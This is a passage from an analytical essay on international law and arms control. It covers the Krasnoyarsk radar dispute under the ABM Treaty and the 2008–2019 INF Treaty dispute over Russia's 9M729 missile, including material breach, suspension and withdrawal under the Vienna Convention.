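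The majority probably had the better legal argument, though Herres's was respectable. Article VI(b) forbids states to "deploy" early-warning radars and does not mention building them, and the International Court of Justice would later distinguish preparation from the wrongful act in the Danube case. But the United States lost warning time with every year of construction at Krasnoyarsk, whereas Hungary lost no water until Czechoslovakia closed the river.

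The State Department's main objection was political. Max Kampelman, one of its senior arms negotiators, called material breach "magic words that signal an intent to withdraw", and almost nobody present wanted to withdraw. Paul Nitze, Shultz's adviser on arms control, feared that the Soviet side would use the Vienna Convention's procedures to keep the United States occupied for years. Webster also expected Soviet diplomats to use every procedural step they could to cause delay, even though the Convention did not bind the United States. He predicted that they would make counter-accusations about the American radars at Thule, in Greenland, and Fylingdales, in England, and claim that the United States wanted to leave the treaty to pursue the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), Reagan's missile defence programme.

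On the other side, Secretary of Defense Frank Carlucci argued that if Reagan would not call this a material breach, no future president would call any violation one. William Burns, who was to lead the American delegation at the review, wanted to be able to threaten a declaration of material breach and have Reagan make it if the threat failed.

Officials who wanted to declare a material breach could not say what would follow. The briefing paper explained that the United States had to declare one only if it wanted to suspend part of the treaty, and no agency had proposed that. A declaration followed by inaction might look weak and make it politically harder to act later.

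Reagan asked the Pentagon to find responses, and it proposed eleven, including keeping old missile submarines in service, deploying fifty more Minuteman missiles and refusing to attend the commission's second session that year. Carlucci forwarded the list in *Memorandum From Secretary of Defense Carlucci*, conceding that all of them had drawbacks and that Congress was unlikely to pay for the military ones. The Pentagon's lawyers also concluded that the United States could lawfully respond proportionately without declaring a material breach. They were describing a countermeasure, and if they were right, even a response that departed from the treaty did not require that declaration.

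### A threat, never a declaration

Reagan settled on a warning. On 8 August 1988 the White House said that if the violation continued, the United States would "have to consider whether to declare" the radar a material breach (Reagan Library (1988)). Burns took the same position to Geneva, where the review opened on 24 August.

Over lunch that day the chief Soviet negotiator, Viktor Karpov, told Burns that his government recognised the radar was in the wrong place. During the week, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* on the review, Karpov suggested fitting baffles to limit the angle of the beam, and later proposed that the two countries run the station together to track objects in deep space. He also said that a faction in the Kremlin strongly opposed destroying the radar, but Burns insisted on demolition.

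The review ended without agreement on 31 August. Burns's delegation announced in its *Unilateral Statement Following ABM Treaty Review* (1988) that the United States "will have to consider declaring this continuing violation a material breach". It reserved all American rights and added that nothing in the review should diminish them, which would help answer any later argument that the United States had acquiesced. The USSR delegation issued its *Soviet Statement in Connection with the Third Review of the Treaty* (1988) a day later. In public it still maintained that the radar was for tracking objects in space, despite what Karpov had said at lunch.

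In December 1988 the administration was still speaking of "the possibility of declaring a material breach" (Reagan Library (1988)). On 18 January 1989, two days before leaving office, Reagan wrote in his diary that the government regarded the radar as a serious breach, and added, "We do not have time to change that to a 'Material Breach'" (quoted in the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* on the presidential transition). The United States had accused the Soviet Union of a violation for years and threatened to declare a material breach, but neither Reagan nor his successor, George H. W. Bush, formally did so.

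### The Soviet admission

By September 1988 the two sides were arguing mainly about how much of the radar to destroy. Karpov wanted to remove only the face of the transmitter antenna and turn the station into an international space research centre. According to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation* for a meeting in Washington, Burns insisted on removing the transmitter and receiver structures because those were the parts that took years to build.

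A year later, at a meeting in Wyoming, Soviet Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze told Secretary of State James Baker that his government would dismantle the station completely. On 23 October 1989 he told the Soviet parliament that the station, "as big as an Egyptian pyramid, directly and openly violated the ABM treaty". He said the leadership had needed time to learn the whole truth, and implied that the military had misled it.

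That account is hard to accept in full. In November 1987 Shevardnadze and five other senior officials signed an internal paper, *Considerations on issues relating to “violations” of the ABM Treaty* (National Security Archive), which already considered dismantling the radar's equipment as a last resort. The paper rejected "all other" American accusations as biased, wording that sets the radar accusation apart.

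The radar station was then demolished. In a letter written as the Warsaw Pact was collapsing, a Soviet reader complained that people were taking sledgehammers to the station and to monuments to Lenin. The Black Vault, an online archive of government documents, holds a translation.

### What changed the Soviet position

The timing suggests that the breach threat was not the main cause. Soviet leaders allowed the visit, stopped construction and discussed dismantling in 1987, before the White House issued its first formal warning. In July 1988, still before that warning, Karpov publicly offered to dismantle the radar if the United States would observe the ABM Treaty for another nine or ten years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility*. American newspapers were already discussing a possible declaration by then, so the prospect may have influenced the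 offer somewhat. But the full concession came in September 1989, long after Reagan had dropped the matter.

The change of leadership mattered more, though it was not enough by itself. Construction continued for two and a half years after Gorbachev took power in March 1985. Shevardnadze's admission in 1989, which is hard to imagine from an earlier Soviet government, was part of a wider break with the past. In the same speech, he condemned the invasion of Afghanistan.

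The strongest pressure probably came from the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) talks. The United States refused to conclude that treaty, or one on space and missile defence, while the radar stood. Carlucci thought this refusal was the most fitting response available, and it required no resources to carry out. Shevardnadze told parliament that dismantling the radar would open the way to a strategic arms agreement. At the Wyoming meeting, the Soviets also stopped insisting on limits on missile defence before START could be concluded (Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Remove Major Obstacle to Arms Treaty*).

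Shevardnadze also justified dismantling the radar as a way to save the ABM Treaty. In its offers, the Soviet government had repeatedly asked for an American commitment to the treaty because it feared that the United States would abandon the treaty for SDI. An uncorrected violation gave the Americans a good legal excuse to do so, and the threat to declare a breach probably worked by reminding the Soviet government that they might use it. The Soviet government gave up the radar without obtaining that commitment. It asserted instead that it could leave START if the United States violated the ABM Treaty, as the Los Angeles Times' *Disagreement Seen on Soviet Concession* reports.

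By staying in the treaty, the United States kept the right to demand the radar's removal. Pike and Rich (1984), writing for the Federation of American Scientists, called the radar an apparently isolated case that the two sides could resolve by negotiation. They were right, though the resolution took five more years. The Americans could afford to wait because the radar was unfinished and far too big to hide. If the violation had been a working weapon hidden in a warehouse, they would have had less time to respond and much weaker evidence.

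### Withdrawal without an accusation

At the 1988 meeting, William Graham, Reagan's science adviser, was the only one to argue openly that the United States would be better off without the ABM Treaty. By 2001 that was the government's position, for reasons that did not involve Russian cheating. President George W. Bush wanted defences against accidental launches and attacks by small hostile states, and argued that the collapse of the Soviet Union had made the treaty obsolete (Penney 2002, *Is that Legal?*).

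The administration also considered suspending only part of the treaty. In November 2001 two Justice Department lawyers advised in *Authority of the President to Suspend Certain Provisions of the ABM Treaty* (Yoo and Delahunty, 2001) that the president could suspend, with or without Russia's consent, the articles that prevented the testing of missile defences. But their advice concerned the president's powers under the American constitution, which are not a ground for suspension under international law. Article 60 could not provide one either, because the United States was not alleging a breach.

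Bush instead withdrew under the treaty's supreme interests clause, so Russia had no accusation to answer. He gave the required six months' notice in December 2001, and the treaty ended the following June. Penney accepted that such notice met the treaty's formal requirement but doubted that the security argument was enough to make the withdrawal lawful. That objection is weak because the clause lets each party judge for itself whether its supreme interests are at risk.

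## The INF missile dispute, 2008–2018

The next major dispute after Krasnoyarsk concerned a cruise missile small enough to travel on a vehicle, and so much easier to hide than a radar. The United States accused Russia of testing the missile in violation of the INF Treaty. For several years Russian officials said they did not know which missile the Americans meant. Later they said it could not fly far enough to violate the treaty. The two sides met twice in the treaty's commission without agreeing on the missile's range.

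### What the treaty banned

Reagan and Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty in December 1987, and it entered into force the following June. Neither side could possess, produce or flight-test ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km, or keep launchers for them. The ban covered both conventional and nuclear missiles, but not those launched from ships or aircraft. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019).

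Much of the later dispute was about how the treaty measures range. The treaty text (Arms Control Association, *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*, 1987) defines a new ballistic missile's range as the longest distance it has flown in tests, and a new cruise missile's range as the distance it could fly before running out of fuel. A state therefore cannot make a long-range cruise missile legal by testing it only over short distances. But someone observing one short flight cannot easily tell how much farther the missile could have flown.

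Article VII also made an exception for land tests of naval and air-launched missiles. Such a missile could fly any distance from a fixed launcher used only for tests, as long as it was "not a missile to be used in a ground-based mode". Whether a launch was legal could thus depend on how the state planned to use the missile, which satellite images cannot show.

### Inspections until 2001, and what remained

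For thirteen years each side could send inspectors to the other's missile bases and support sites at short notice, up to twenty times a year at first and ten by the end. American inspectors also watched the gates of a missile plant at Votkinsk, in Russia, while Soviet inspectors watched a former plant at Magna, Utah. Meier (2018), in *European Security and the Future of the INF Treaty*, counts 851 inspections of all kinds.

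The right to inspect expired in 2001. Gray and Costlow (2018) write in *Time to Withdraw from the INF Treaty* that the United States apparently made no real effort to extend it. Even an extension might not have exposed the Russian missile, because inspectors could visit only sites the treaty covered and could not enter missile factories.

After that, each side relied on its own satellites and other intelligence. The treaty still prohibited concealment that would defeat them, but the only joint body left for compliance disputes was the Special Verification Commission. If either side asked for a meeting, the other had to attend. The two chief delegates took turns presiding, the discussions were confidential, and the main results were documents that both sides signed, according to a history of the American inspection agency on the Federation of American Scientists' website. In November 1998,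 for example, the United States, Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine signed seven agreements on carrying out the treaty, as *INF Implementation Agreements* (Disarmament Diplomacy, 1998) records. The three smaller states took part because they had inherited Soviet missile sites. The commission stopped meeting after 2003 because, in Gray and Costlow's words, "there was simply nothing to talk about".

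### The American case against the 9M729

*Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation*, from November 2018, gives the fullest public account of the accusation. According to Coats, Russia probably began developing the missile, the 9M729, in secret by the mid-2000s. Russia first flew it well over 500 km from a fixed launcher, which the treaty would have permitted if the missile were a naval weapon. It then flew the same missile less than 500 km from a mobile launcher, which would have been legal for a short-range army weapon. Together, the tests gave Russia a mobile ground-launched missile with a prohibited range.

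If Coats was right about the facts, the legal conclusion follows easily. The long flights show the missile's range, the mobile launches show that Russia meant to use it on land, and the exception for fixed launchers never applied. It is harder to prove that both sets of tests involved the same missile. Coats acknowledged that the 9M729 closely resembled other cruise missiles that its designer, the Novator bureau, was developing at the time, and that Russia tested permitted missiles at the same site. Anyone without access to the intelligence had to trust that American analysts had correctly distinguished the missiles.

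The two kinds of test also help explain why the United States took so long to raise the issue. American intelligence noticed the flights in 2008, and the Obama administration told Congress about its concerns in late 2011, Russia in May 2013, the NATO allies in January 2014 and the public that July. Two senators asked whether the administration had kept quiet to protect New START, a treaty on long-range nuclear weapons that the Senate was debating in 2010. Rose Gottemoeller, the State Department's senior arms control official, later testified that Russia could have been developing a lawful sea-launched or air-launched missile, and that analysts did not learn it was ground-launched until later in the test series. Her explanation is consistent with Coats's account and covers the delay up to 2011, but not the additional year and a half before the administration confronted Russia.

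The 2014 accusation did not name the missile or present any evidence. Outside analysts suggested the R-500, a cruise missile for the army's Iskander launcher, and the RS-26, a ballistic missile, but American officials ruled out both. In 2017 the State Department listed what it had told Russia privately, including the launcher vehicle's designation, the companies involved and the test coordinates. That November Christopher Ford, a National Security Council official, finally named the 9M729 in a speech, according to CSIS's *US Official Identifies Missile Believed to Violate INF Treaty*. A year later, even Coats gave no dates or exact distances for individual flights.

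The secrecy was partly meant to protect sources. Coats said that Russia kept demanding more information to learn how the United States had detected the violation. The Diplomat's *Revealed US Intelligence Chief Clarifies the Nature of Russia's INF Treaty Violation* (2018) suggests that there was also less of a "smoking gun" to release, because the case did not rest on one plainly illegal launch.

The secrecy probably made it harder to convince allies. In December 2017 NATO said only that allies had identified a Russian missile that raised serious concerns. In October 2018 its secretary general, Jens Stoltenberg, still described a violation only as the "most plausible assessment". NATO fully endorsed the American finding in December 2018.

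### Russia's denials and the display

When American officials first raised the matter, Russia said it had investigated and considered the case closed. From 2014 it refused to discuss the accusation in detail, saying it could not tell which missile the Americans meant. After Washington named the 9M729, Russia acknowledged that the missile existed but maintained that it was legal. In November 2018 Sergey Ryabkov, the deputy foreign minister, described it as an upgraded missile for the Iskander system. He said it had flown to its maximum range on 18 September 2017 and covered less than 480 km.

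Ryabkov's answer did not address the accusation. Coats had described a test programme that Russia completed by 2015, and Russia still refused to answer questions about the long flights from the fixed launcher. The 2017 flight could establish the missile's range only if the missile had used all its fuel, and the Americans had only Russia's word that it had.

According to the Russian state news agency Sputnik (2018), Ryabkov also pointed out that the treaty did not require Russia to show anyone the missile. He was right, since the inspection rights had lapsed. But in January 2019 Russia offered to display it and demonstrate its range if the United States would show that its missile defence launchers in Romania could not fire cruise missiles. American negotiators refused, saying that an inspection could not confirm how far the missile could fly. They insisted that Russia destroy the missile,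 its launchers and the supporting infrastructure.

On 23 January Russia displayed the missile's canister to foreign military attachés and journalists. Officers said that the 9M729 was slightly longer than the similar, permitted 9M728 because it had a larger warhead and guidance system, and that the extra length did not increase its range. The United States and other NATO countries stayed away. They had good reason to doubt the display, because nobody can judge a missile's range from its canister. But a proper inspection would have been more useful than the Americans acknowledged. The Congressional Research Service notes that fuel capacity and weight help to estimate a cruise missile's range, and inspectors might have been able to measure them. They would still have needed proof that the missile in front of them was the one Russia had tested.

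### Russia's accusations against the United States

Russia in turn accused the United States of three violations. The weakest accusation concerned target missiles. To test its missile defences, the United States fired at rockets such as the Hera, which used motors from retired long-range missiles and flew about 1,000 km. Russia argued that these were in fact intermediate-range missiles. But the treaty expressly allowed older rocket stages for research, with limits on the number and location of the launchers, and the United States replied that its targets had never carried weapons.

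The complaint about armed drones had more support in the treaty's text. The treaty defines a cruise missile as an "unmanned, self-propelled vehicle" that flies by aerodynamic lift, and it bans ground-launched ones that deliver weapons over the prohibited distances. Some American drones seem to fit that description. Brian McKeon, a Pentagon official, told Congress that the treaty does not restrict "two-way, reusable" aircraft. That distinction between drones and missiles is sensible, but the treaty's definition does not include it.

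Russia pressed hardest on its accusation about Aegis Ashore, the American missile defence site at Deveselu in Romania, which became operational in May 2016. The site used a version of the Mk-41 launcher, which on American warships also fires Tomahawk cruise missiles. Russia argued that putting the launcher on land made it a launcher for banned missiles. The United States answered that the Mk-41 had never contained or launched a prohibited missile, and that the version on land lacked the software and equipment to fire one.

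The United States had the better legal argument, because the treaty covered launchers of ground-launched missiles and the Tomahawks in question were naval. But Russia could not confirm from outside that the launchers lacked the software to fire Tomahawks. The Congressional Research Service notes that other arms treaties required visible differences between similar systems but this one did not, and suggests that the United States might do more to reassure Russia.

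Even a valid complaint about the Romanian site would not have excused the 9M729. In the Danube case, Hungary's own breach counted against it because it had led to Czechoslovakia's, but Russia had begun developing its missile about ten years before the Romanian site opened. Russia also could not easily claim that American violations had driven it to build a banned missile while denying that it had built one.

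Russia had a reason to want such a missile. In 2007 Sergei Ivanov, then a senior Russian official, told the American defence secretary that Russia wanted to leave the treaty so that it could counter Iran, Pakistan and China. Russia could have withdrawn on six months' notice under the supreme interests clause. Coats believed that it stayed to keep the United States bound while Russia quietly built the missiles. *U.S., Russia Discuss INF Disputes* (Reif, 2016) reports that in October 2016 President Vladimir Putin was still complaining that Russia's neighbours had such weapons, but added that "we believe it is necessary to honor this treaty".

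### The commission meets again

The United States did not ask for a meeting of the Special Verification Commission until October 2016, more than two years after its public accusation. Delegations from the five states met in Geneva on 15 and 16 November. The U.S. State Department's *Special Verification Commission (INF Treaty) Held 30th Session November 15-16 in Geneva* (2016) is two sentences long and reports only that the delegations discussed compliance. An official told Reif that the department had nothing else to announce.

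Russia deployed the missile in December 2016, according to American press reports, and General Paul Selva, the second-ranking American officer, confirmed the deployment to Congress the following March. The commission met again from 12 to 14 December 2017, two weeks after Ford had named the 9M729. This time the participants agreed that the treaty was important and that they would work to preserve it, but Russia still denied that the missile had flown farther than the treaty allowed.

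The commission could not make a finding against Russia without Russia's agreement. The treaty required the parties to meet and "resolve questions," but the commission had no independent members to settle disputes and no power to send inspectors. The Standing Consultative Commission had the same weakness, but the Krasnoyarsk radar was visible from space, so the United States could make a convincing case without that commission's help.

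According to the Congressional Research Service, the United States could have used the meetings to list the suspicious flights, Russia could have produced its own data from those flights, and the two delegations could have reviewed the data together. The commission could also have approved technical changes to the inspection procedures without going back to the Senate, according to The White House's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty Message* (1988). But reviewing the flights this way would have required the United States to reveal some of what its sensors could detect and Russia, if guilty, to supply the evidence against itself.

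### Why Obama's officials wrote "violation"

The State Department's report of July 2014 found Russia "in violation of its obligations" under the INF Treaty. It did not call this a material breach, although the legal case for doing so was strong. The treaty existed to eliminate these missiles, so the bans on possessing and testing them were essential to its purpose. The definition in Article 60 does not require that a violation give the violator a significant military advantage. James Mattis, before becoming defence secretary in 2017, said that this one would not give Russia such an advantage. The withdrawal clause did not prevent the United States from claiming a material breach either, because the analysis Reagan sent to the Senate in 1988 described the right to withdraw as additional to a party's rights "in the event of a material breach".

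Within hours of the first press report, the international lawyer Duncan Hollis noticed that the word "material" was missing from the American accusation against Russia. In *Is Violating “Serious Obligations” of the INF Treaty the same as its “Material Breach”?* (Opinio Juris, 2014), he pointed out that the remedies for material breach are suspension and termination, whereas the Obama administration wanted to keep Russia bound by the treaty for as long as possible and discourage it from withdrawing.

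Hollis inferred the administration's reasons from its wording, but other evidence supports his inference. Obama's officials repeatedly said that the treaty still served American security and that they wanted Russia to comply again. In the Krasnoyarsk debate, Kampelman had warned that declaring a material breach would signal an intent to withdraw. Members of Congress also knew the difference between the terms. A House draft of the 2015 defence bill accused Russia of "material breach" and asked the president to consider whether to stay in the treaty. The final version omitted both provisions and called for the treaty to remain in effect.

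The United States still had legal options after calling Russia's conduct a "violation" rather than a material breach. Hollis suggested that it might be relying on the law of state responsibility, which permits countermeasures. The Trump administration's first measures, in December 2017, did not depend on that law. The administration imposed sanctions on companies involved in making the missile and began research on an American equivalent. The treaty allowed such research as long as the United States did not produce or flight-test the missile. The United States could also still claim a material breach later. The State Department repeated its accusation every year, which would have made it hard for Russia to argue that the United States had acquiesced.

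This policy seemed at first to restrain Russia. In December 2015 Gottemoeller told Congress that Russia had not deployed the missile because doing so would confirm the violation to the world. Russia deployed it a year later, which undermined that argument. By August 2018 Gray and Costlow were arguing that the treaty had collapsed, and that staying in it would convince future treaty partners that the United States did not take violations seriously. In the defence act passed that summer, Congress expressed its view that Russia was in material breach and that the United States could lawfully suspend the treaty. The administration adopted the term "material breach" in December.

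## The US suspension and withdrawal from the INF Treaty, 2018–2019

On 20 October 2018, President Donald Trump announced that the United States would leave the INF Treaty, six weeks before his administration formally accused Russia of a material breach. He told reporters in Nevada that Russia had not honoured the agreement and that "we're going to pull out". He added that the United States would have to develop the banned missiles unless Russia and China both agreed not to, as Galbraith records in *Contemporary Practice of the United States Relating to International Law* (2019). John Bolton, his national security adviser, conveyed the decision in Moscow three days later. Sergey Ryabkov, the Russian deputy foreign minister, said afterwards that American officials had called it "final" and not "an invitation for dialogue", according to the Arms Control Association.

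Neither Trump nor Bolton explained which legal route they meant to take. Anderson (2018), in *Three Ways to Leave the INF Treaty*, pointed out that they spoke of both "terminating" and "withdrawing", blamed Russian breaches, and seemed to want Russia to comply again. That last aim was consistent only with suspension, because termination or withdrawal would have left no treaty for Russia to comply with.

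The announcement dismayed European governments. The Moscow Times' *U.S. Issues 60-Day Ultimatum for Russia to Comply With Nuclear Treaty* (2018) reports that allies led by Germany pressed Secretary of State Mike Pompeo to give diplomacy a last chance at a NATO meeting in Brussels on 4 December. Chancellor Angela Merkel persuaded Trump to wait sixty days, according to the Arms Control Association's *As INF Treaty Falls, New START Teeters*. The NATO foreign ministers endorsed the American finding of material breach.

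### The warning of 4 December 2018

Pompeo announced in Brussels that the United States had found Russia in material breach. The United States would "suspend our obligations as a remedy" in sixty days unless Russia returned to full and verifiable compliance. He promised the United States would not test, produce or deploy any banned missile in the meantime, and said the six-month withdrawal period would begin when the sixty days ended.

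That evening the American embassy in Moscow delivered a diplomatic note with the same warning. In it, the United States threatened to suspend its obligations toward the "other Treaty Parties", according to an analysis by the law lecturer Maria Xiouri on Opinio Juris. The State Department said Russia had violated Articles I, IV and VI of the treaty, which require the parties to eliminate the missiles and ban their possession, production and testing. The department called these provisions "essential to the accomplishment of the Treaty's object and purpose", which is almost word for word the definition of material breach in Article 60 of the Vienna Convention.

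Aljahani (2020), in *Legality of Suspension of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*, doubts whether Washington ever sent a written notice of suspension and objects that it never named the provision Russia had broken. Xiouri's quotations answer both points. Russia also confirmed receiving the documents. Maria Zakharova, the foreign ministry spokeswoman, told reporters the next day that they contained "groundless allegations" and that the Americans had presented no proof (The Moscow Times, 2018).

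The U.S. State Department's *Briefing on the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF)* (2018) records a call with journalists two days after the warning. Jon Huntsman, the American ambassador in Moscow, said that the administration was "implementing the President's October 20 decision". He saw no reason to believe that Russia would comply, and he rejected the word "ultimatum" because American officials had raised the violation at a high level about thirty times in five years. Andrea Thompson, the under secretary for arms control, said that Russia could comply by getting rid of the missile or its launcher, or by modifying the missile so that it could not exceed the range limit. By the time the two governments met in Geneva on 15 January, the Americans had dropped the option of modifying the missile and would accept only its destruction.

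### Two notices on one day

On 2 February 2019 the United States took two separate legal steps. The State Department announced that "in accordance with customary international law" it had suspended American obligations under the treaty, effective that day, in response to Russia's material breach. It also notified Russia and the other parties that the United States would withdraw in six months under Article XV, the treaty's supreme interests clause. That clause requires a statement of the extraordinary events behind the decision, and the department named only one, "Russia's continued noncompliance". *United States Initiates Withdrawal from Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* (2019) reproduces the main passages. Pifer writes in *What the death of the INF Treaty means for Kyiv* that the notice went to the embassies of all the treaty parties, including Ukraine's.

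The United States cited the same missile to justify both steps, but only the suspension legally required an actual breach. If an independent panel had later found that the 9M729 could fly only 480 km, the suspension would have been unlawful from the start, but the withdrawal would probably still have been valid.

Article XV is self-judging, so the United States did not have to prove to anyone that its supreme interests were in danger. Aljahani disagrees and thinks that the withdrawal required material evidence of that danger. Aljahani's argument that suspension and withdrawal were compatible is stronger. Article XV does not mention suspension as a step toward withdrawal, but a state can suspend a treaty under the general law of treaties.

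### Russia's suspension and the end of the treaty

President Vladimir Putin responded the same day, telling his foreign and defence ministers that the Americans were suspending their participation and "we are suspending it too". The foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said the United States had been in breach of the treaty since 1999, when it began testing armed drones. Behles (2019) quotes both men in *Russia Announces Suspension of Nuclear Arms Control Treaty with the U.S*.

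On 4 March, Putin signed a decree suspending Russia's obligations until the United States ended its violations or the treaty expired, as Isachenkov reports in *Putin suspends Russian obligations under INF nuclear pact* (2019). The lower house of Russia's parliament adopted a law to the same effect on 18 June. Xiouri concludes that Russia, too, was relying on Article 60, because a Russian official described the suspension as a response to a "gross violation" by the United States.

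Russia's accusations were doubtful, and its claim had other weaknesses. In the dispute between Greece and North Macedonia, the International Court of Justice had required Greece to show that its conduct was a response to the alleged breach. Putin's remarks on 2 February tied Russia's suspension to the American suspension rather than to the alleged American breaches. The date Lavrov gave also exposed Russia to the objection that it had tolerated the drones for twenty years, which it would have needed a record of steady protest to answer.

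The six-month notice period ended on 2 August 2019. In a release quoted by TheBlaze, the State Department again said that Russia's conduct jeopardised American supreme interests. Mark Esper, the new defence secretary, called the withdrawal "a direct result of Russia's sustained and repeated violations" (the U.S. Department of Defense's *U.S. Withdraws From Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* (2019)). The Russian foreign ministry confirmed that the treaty had ended but attributed this to the United States, according to TASS's *Pompeo says US quits INF Treaty* (2019).

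### Sixty days instead of three months

Russia received the American note on 4 December, so the three months' notice in Article 65 would have run until 4 March. By that measure, the United States suspended the treaty thirty days too early.

If Zakharova's statement counted as an objection, waiting until March would not have been enough either. In that case, neither government could have asked for conciliation until December 2019, four months after the treaty ended.

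The United States has not joined the Convention, so the timetable bound it only if it was also customary law. Anderson writes that lawyers generally do not regard the procedural articles as custom. Aljahani thinks the articles bind the United States anyway, partly because the International Court of Justice has never held that any provision of the Convention falls outside custom. The Court's silence is weak evidence, and the Danube judgment better supports a customary duty to give notice and consult in good faith, with no fixed period.

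By that standard, the United States probably did enough. Russia had known of the accusation since 2013, and the two sides had discussed it at two meetings of the treaty's commission and in dozens of other talks. The best argument against the United States is that the last sixty days were a formality. Huntsman's remarks, and Ryabkov's account of what American officials told Moscow in October, suggest that Washington had already decided. But the administration did state what would change its decision, and Russia did not act on the demand.

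Aljahani offers a different defence, that the Americans may have treated the breach as a case of special urgency, for which Article 65 allows shorter notice. This is hard to believe, because American intelligence had been watching the missile for a decade. The sixty-day period came from a request by allies for more time. Russia's case for urgency was weaker. Putin's decree referred to "urgent measures" and allowed no waiting period, even though Russia is a party to the Convention. By then the American site in Romania had been operating for almost three years, and the drone complaint went back to 1999.

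### The years of delay

Russia might also have argued that the United States had waited too long and lost its claim under Article 45. Acquiescence is difficult to argue for the years after 2014, because the United States publicly accused Russia every year. The argument seems stronger for the period before American officials first confronted Russia in 2013, but a state cannot acquiesce in a breach it has not yet identified, and for part of that time American analysts had not ruled out that the missile was lawful.

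Russia could have made more of the article's other test, express agreement that the treaty remains in force. The United States had joined in promising to "preserve and strengthen" the treaty in a statement from the commission's December 2017 meeting, quoted by the Congressional Research Service. Washington had named the missile by then, so Russia could have called this an express agreement with full knowledge of the facts.

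The argument would probably have failed. The Americans had called that meeting to accuse Russia of a violation, and a government is hardly giving up its remedies when it says it wants to save a treaty and demands that its partner obey it. The violation also continued after 2017. By the end of 2018, American officials said Russia had several battalions equipped with the missile, and any American concession in 2017 could not easily excuse missiles that Russia produced later. Even if the argument had succeeded, it would have defeated only the suspension, not the withdrawal.

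### Whose obligations the suspension lifted

In the December note and again in February, the United States said it was suspending "its obligations". Xiouri objects that suspension under the law of treaties applies in both directions, so a lawful American suspension would also have released Russia from its obligations toward the United States.

American officials spoke as if the treaty still bound Russia after the suspension. Thompson told the German broadcaster DW (2019) that during the six months Russia could "still" return to compliance, while suspension "frees our obligations under the treaty". On the day the treaty ended, NATO declared that Russia remained in violation. But if the United States had validly suspended the whole treaty in February, Russia would have violated no treaty duty to the United States by building a 9M729 in April, though it would still have been responsible for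 the missiles it had built before the suspension.

A countermeasure would have fitted the American position better than a suspension under Article 60, because it would have left Russia bound by the treaty. The phrase "customary international law" in the February announcement could equally cover either. But a countermeasure does not require a material breach, and the State Department had taken care to allege one in the language of Article 60. The department was most likely relying on Article 60 and described its effects as more favourable to the United States than they were.

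Xiouri also concludes that if the American suspension was lawful, Russia could not cite it as a breach to justify suspending the treaty in turn. On this view, Russia did not need to suspend its obligations toward the United States, because the American suspension had already released it from them. Russia's own suspension affected only its obligations toward the other former Soviet states, if it had any.

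### Two parties or five

The INF Treaty began with two parties. After the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine joined Russia in carrying it out, so Xiouri counts five parties and treats the treaty as multilateral.

Anderson starts from the opposite assumption. Under a separate Vienna convention, on the succession of states to treaties, when a state breaks up, its treaty with one partner becomes a set of bilateral treaties, one between that partner and each successor that accepts it. Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union belonged to that convention, and few lawyers regard it as customary law. But the United States settled what would happen to many Soviet treaties in separate talks with each new state, which suggests it took a similar view. It also tried to make the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty multilateral through a follow-on agreement, which never took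 effect. Anderson thinks the original treaty most likely remained bilateral until the United States withdrew in 2002.

The parties' conduct under the INF Treaty supports Xiouri. The five delegations met as one commission, and the United States has said that it sought to "multilateralize" the treaty. The State Department's 2015 compliance report described Russia and "the other 11 successor states" as remaining parties, which would make thirteen. The notices sent to every party in February 2019 are weaker evidence, because the United States would also have had to notify each partner under a set of two-party treaties. Otherwise it would have remained bound toward Kazakhstan not to build missiles. The US warning that "the Treaty will terminate" suggests a set of two-party treaties, because one party's departure does not normally end a treaty among five.

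The number of parties determined what the United States could do alone, as a comparison based on Anderson's analysis shows.

| Exit | If the treaty had two parties | If it had five | How to return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspension for material breach | The United States may act alone | The United States may act alone if the breach specially affects it or radically changes every party's position | Both sides resume performance |
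| Termination for material breach | The United States may act alone | Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine must all agree | A new treaty, which in practice needs two-thirds of the Senate |
| Withdrawal under Article XV | Six months' notice; the treaty ends | Six months' notice; the treaty continues among the rest | A new treaty or readmission, again with two-thirds of the Senate |

With five parties to the treaty, the breach of a missile ban would easily have met the condition for suspending the whole treaty. Termination would have required the consent of Belarus, Russia's close ally, which was very unlikely to agree that Russia had cheated. Xiouri presumes that this is why the United States used Article XV.

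Counting five parties also makes it harder to explain how the treaty ended. If the treaty was multilateral, it should have stayed in force among the four former Soviet states after the United States withdrew, and Russia would still have owed Ukraine a ban on the 9M729. But Russia declared that the treaty had terminated for all five. Xiouri suggests that this declaration, together with similar ones by Belarus and Ukraine, might amount to termination by consent. Kazakhstan made no such declaration, so one would have to infer its consent from its silence.

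### Why the United States did not stop at suspension

Suspension would have allowed the United States to build and test the same missiles as Russia while keeping the treaty available for later use. Anderson thought a prudent administration would go no further than suspension, at least until Congress clearly supported a full exit.

In section 1244 of the defence act for 2019, Congress had already declared, in language borrowed from Article 60, that the United States could suspend the treaty "in whole or in part" for as long as Russia's breach continued. It also called there for steps to bring Russia back into compliance, and Anderson infers that Congress wanted the treaty to survive. Section 1243 required the president to report by 15 January 2019 on whether Russia was in material breach and whether the treaty's bans still bound the United States under American law.

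These provisions put little pressure on Trump. The declaration was a "sense of Congress", which has no binding force. An earlier House version had made it a statement of policy, and the Congressional Research Service interprets the change as leaving the president to determine whether there was a breach. A year earlier, the House had also voted to end the missile ban's force in American law if the president found that Russia was violating it, but the final act omitted that provision. Congress had meanwhile ordered work on an American missile of the banned type. Congress clearly favoured suspension, but it never prohibited withdrawal.

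Anderson warned that withdrawal might lead to a lawsuit. American courts give a president the least room to act when Congress opposes the action, even implicitly, and the Constitution does not specify who may end a treaty. Congress did not sue. According to Defense Daily, nine Democratic senators and one independent reintroduced a bill on 31 January 2019 to withhold funding for buying, testing or deploying the missiles until the administration had, among other things, named an ally willing to host them.

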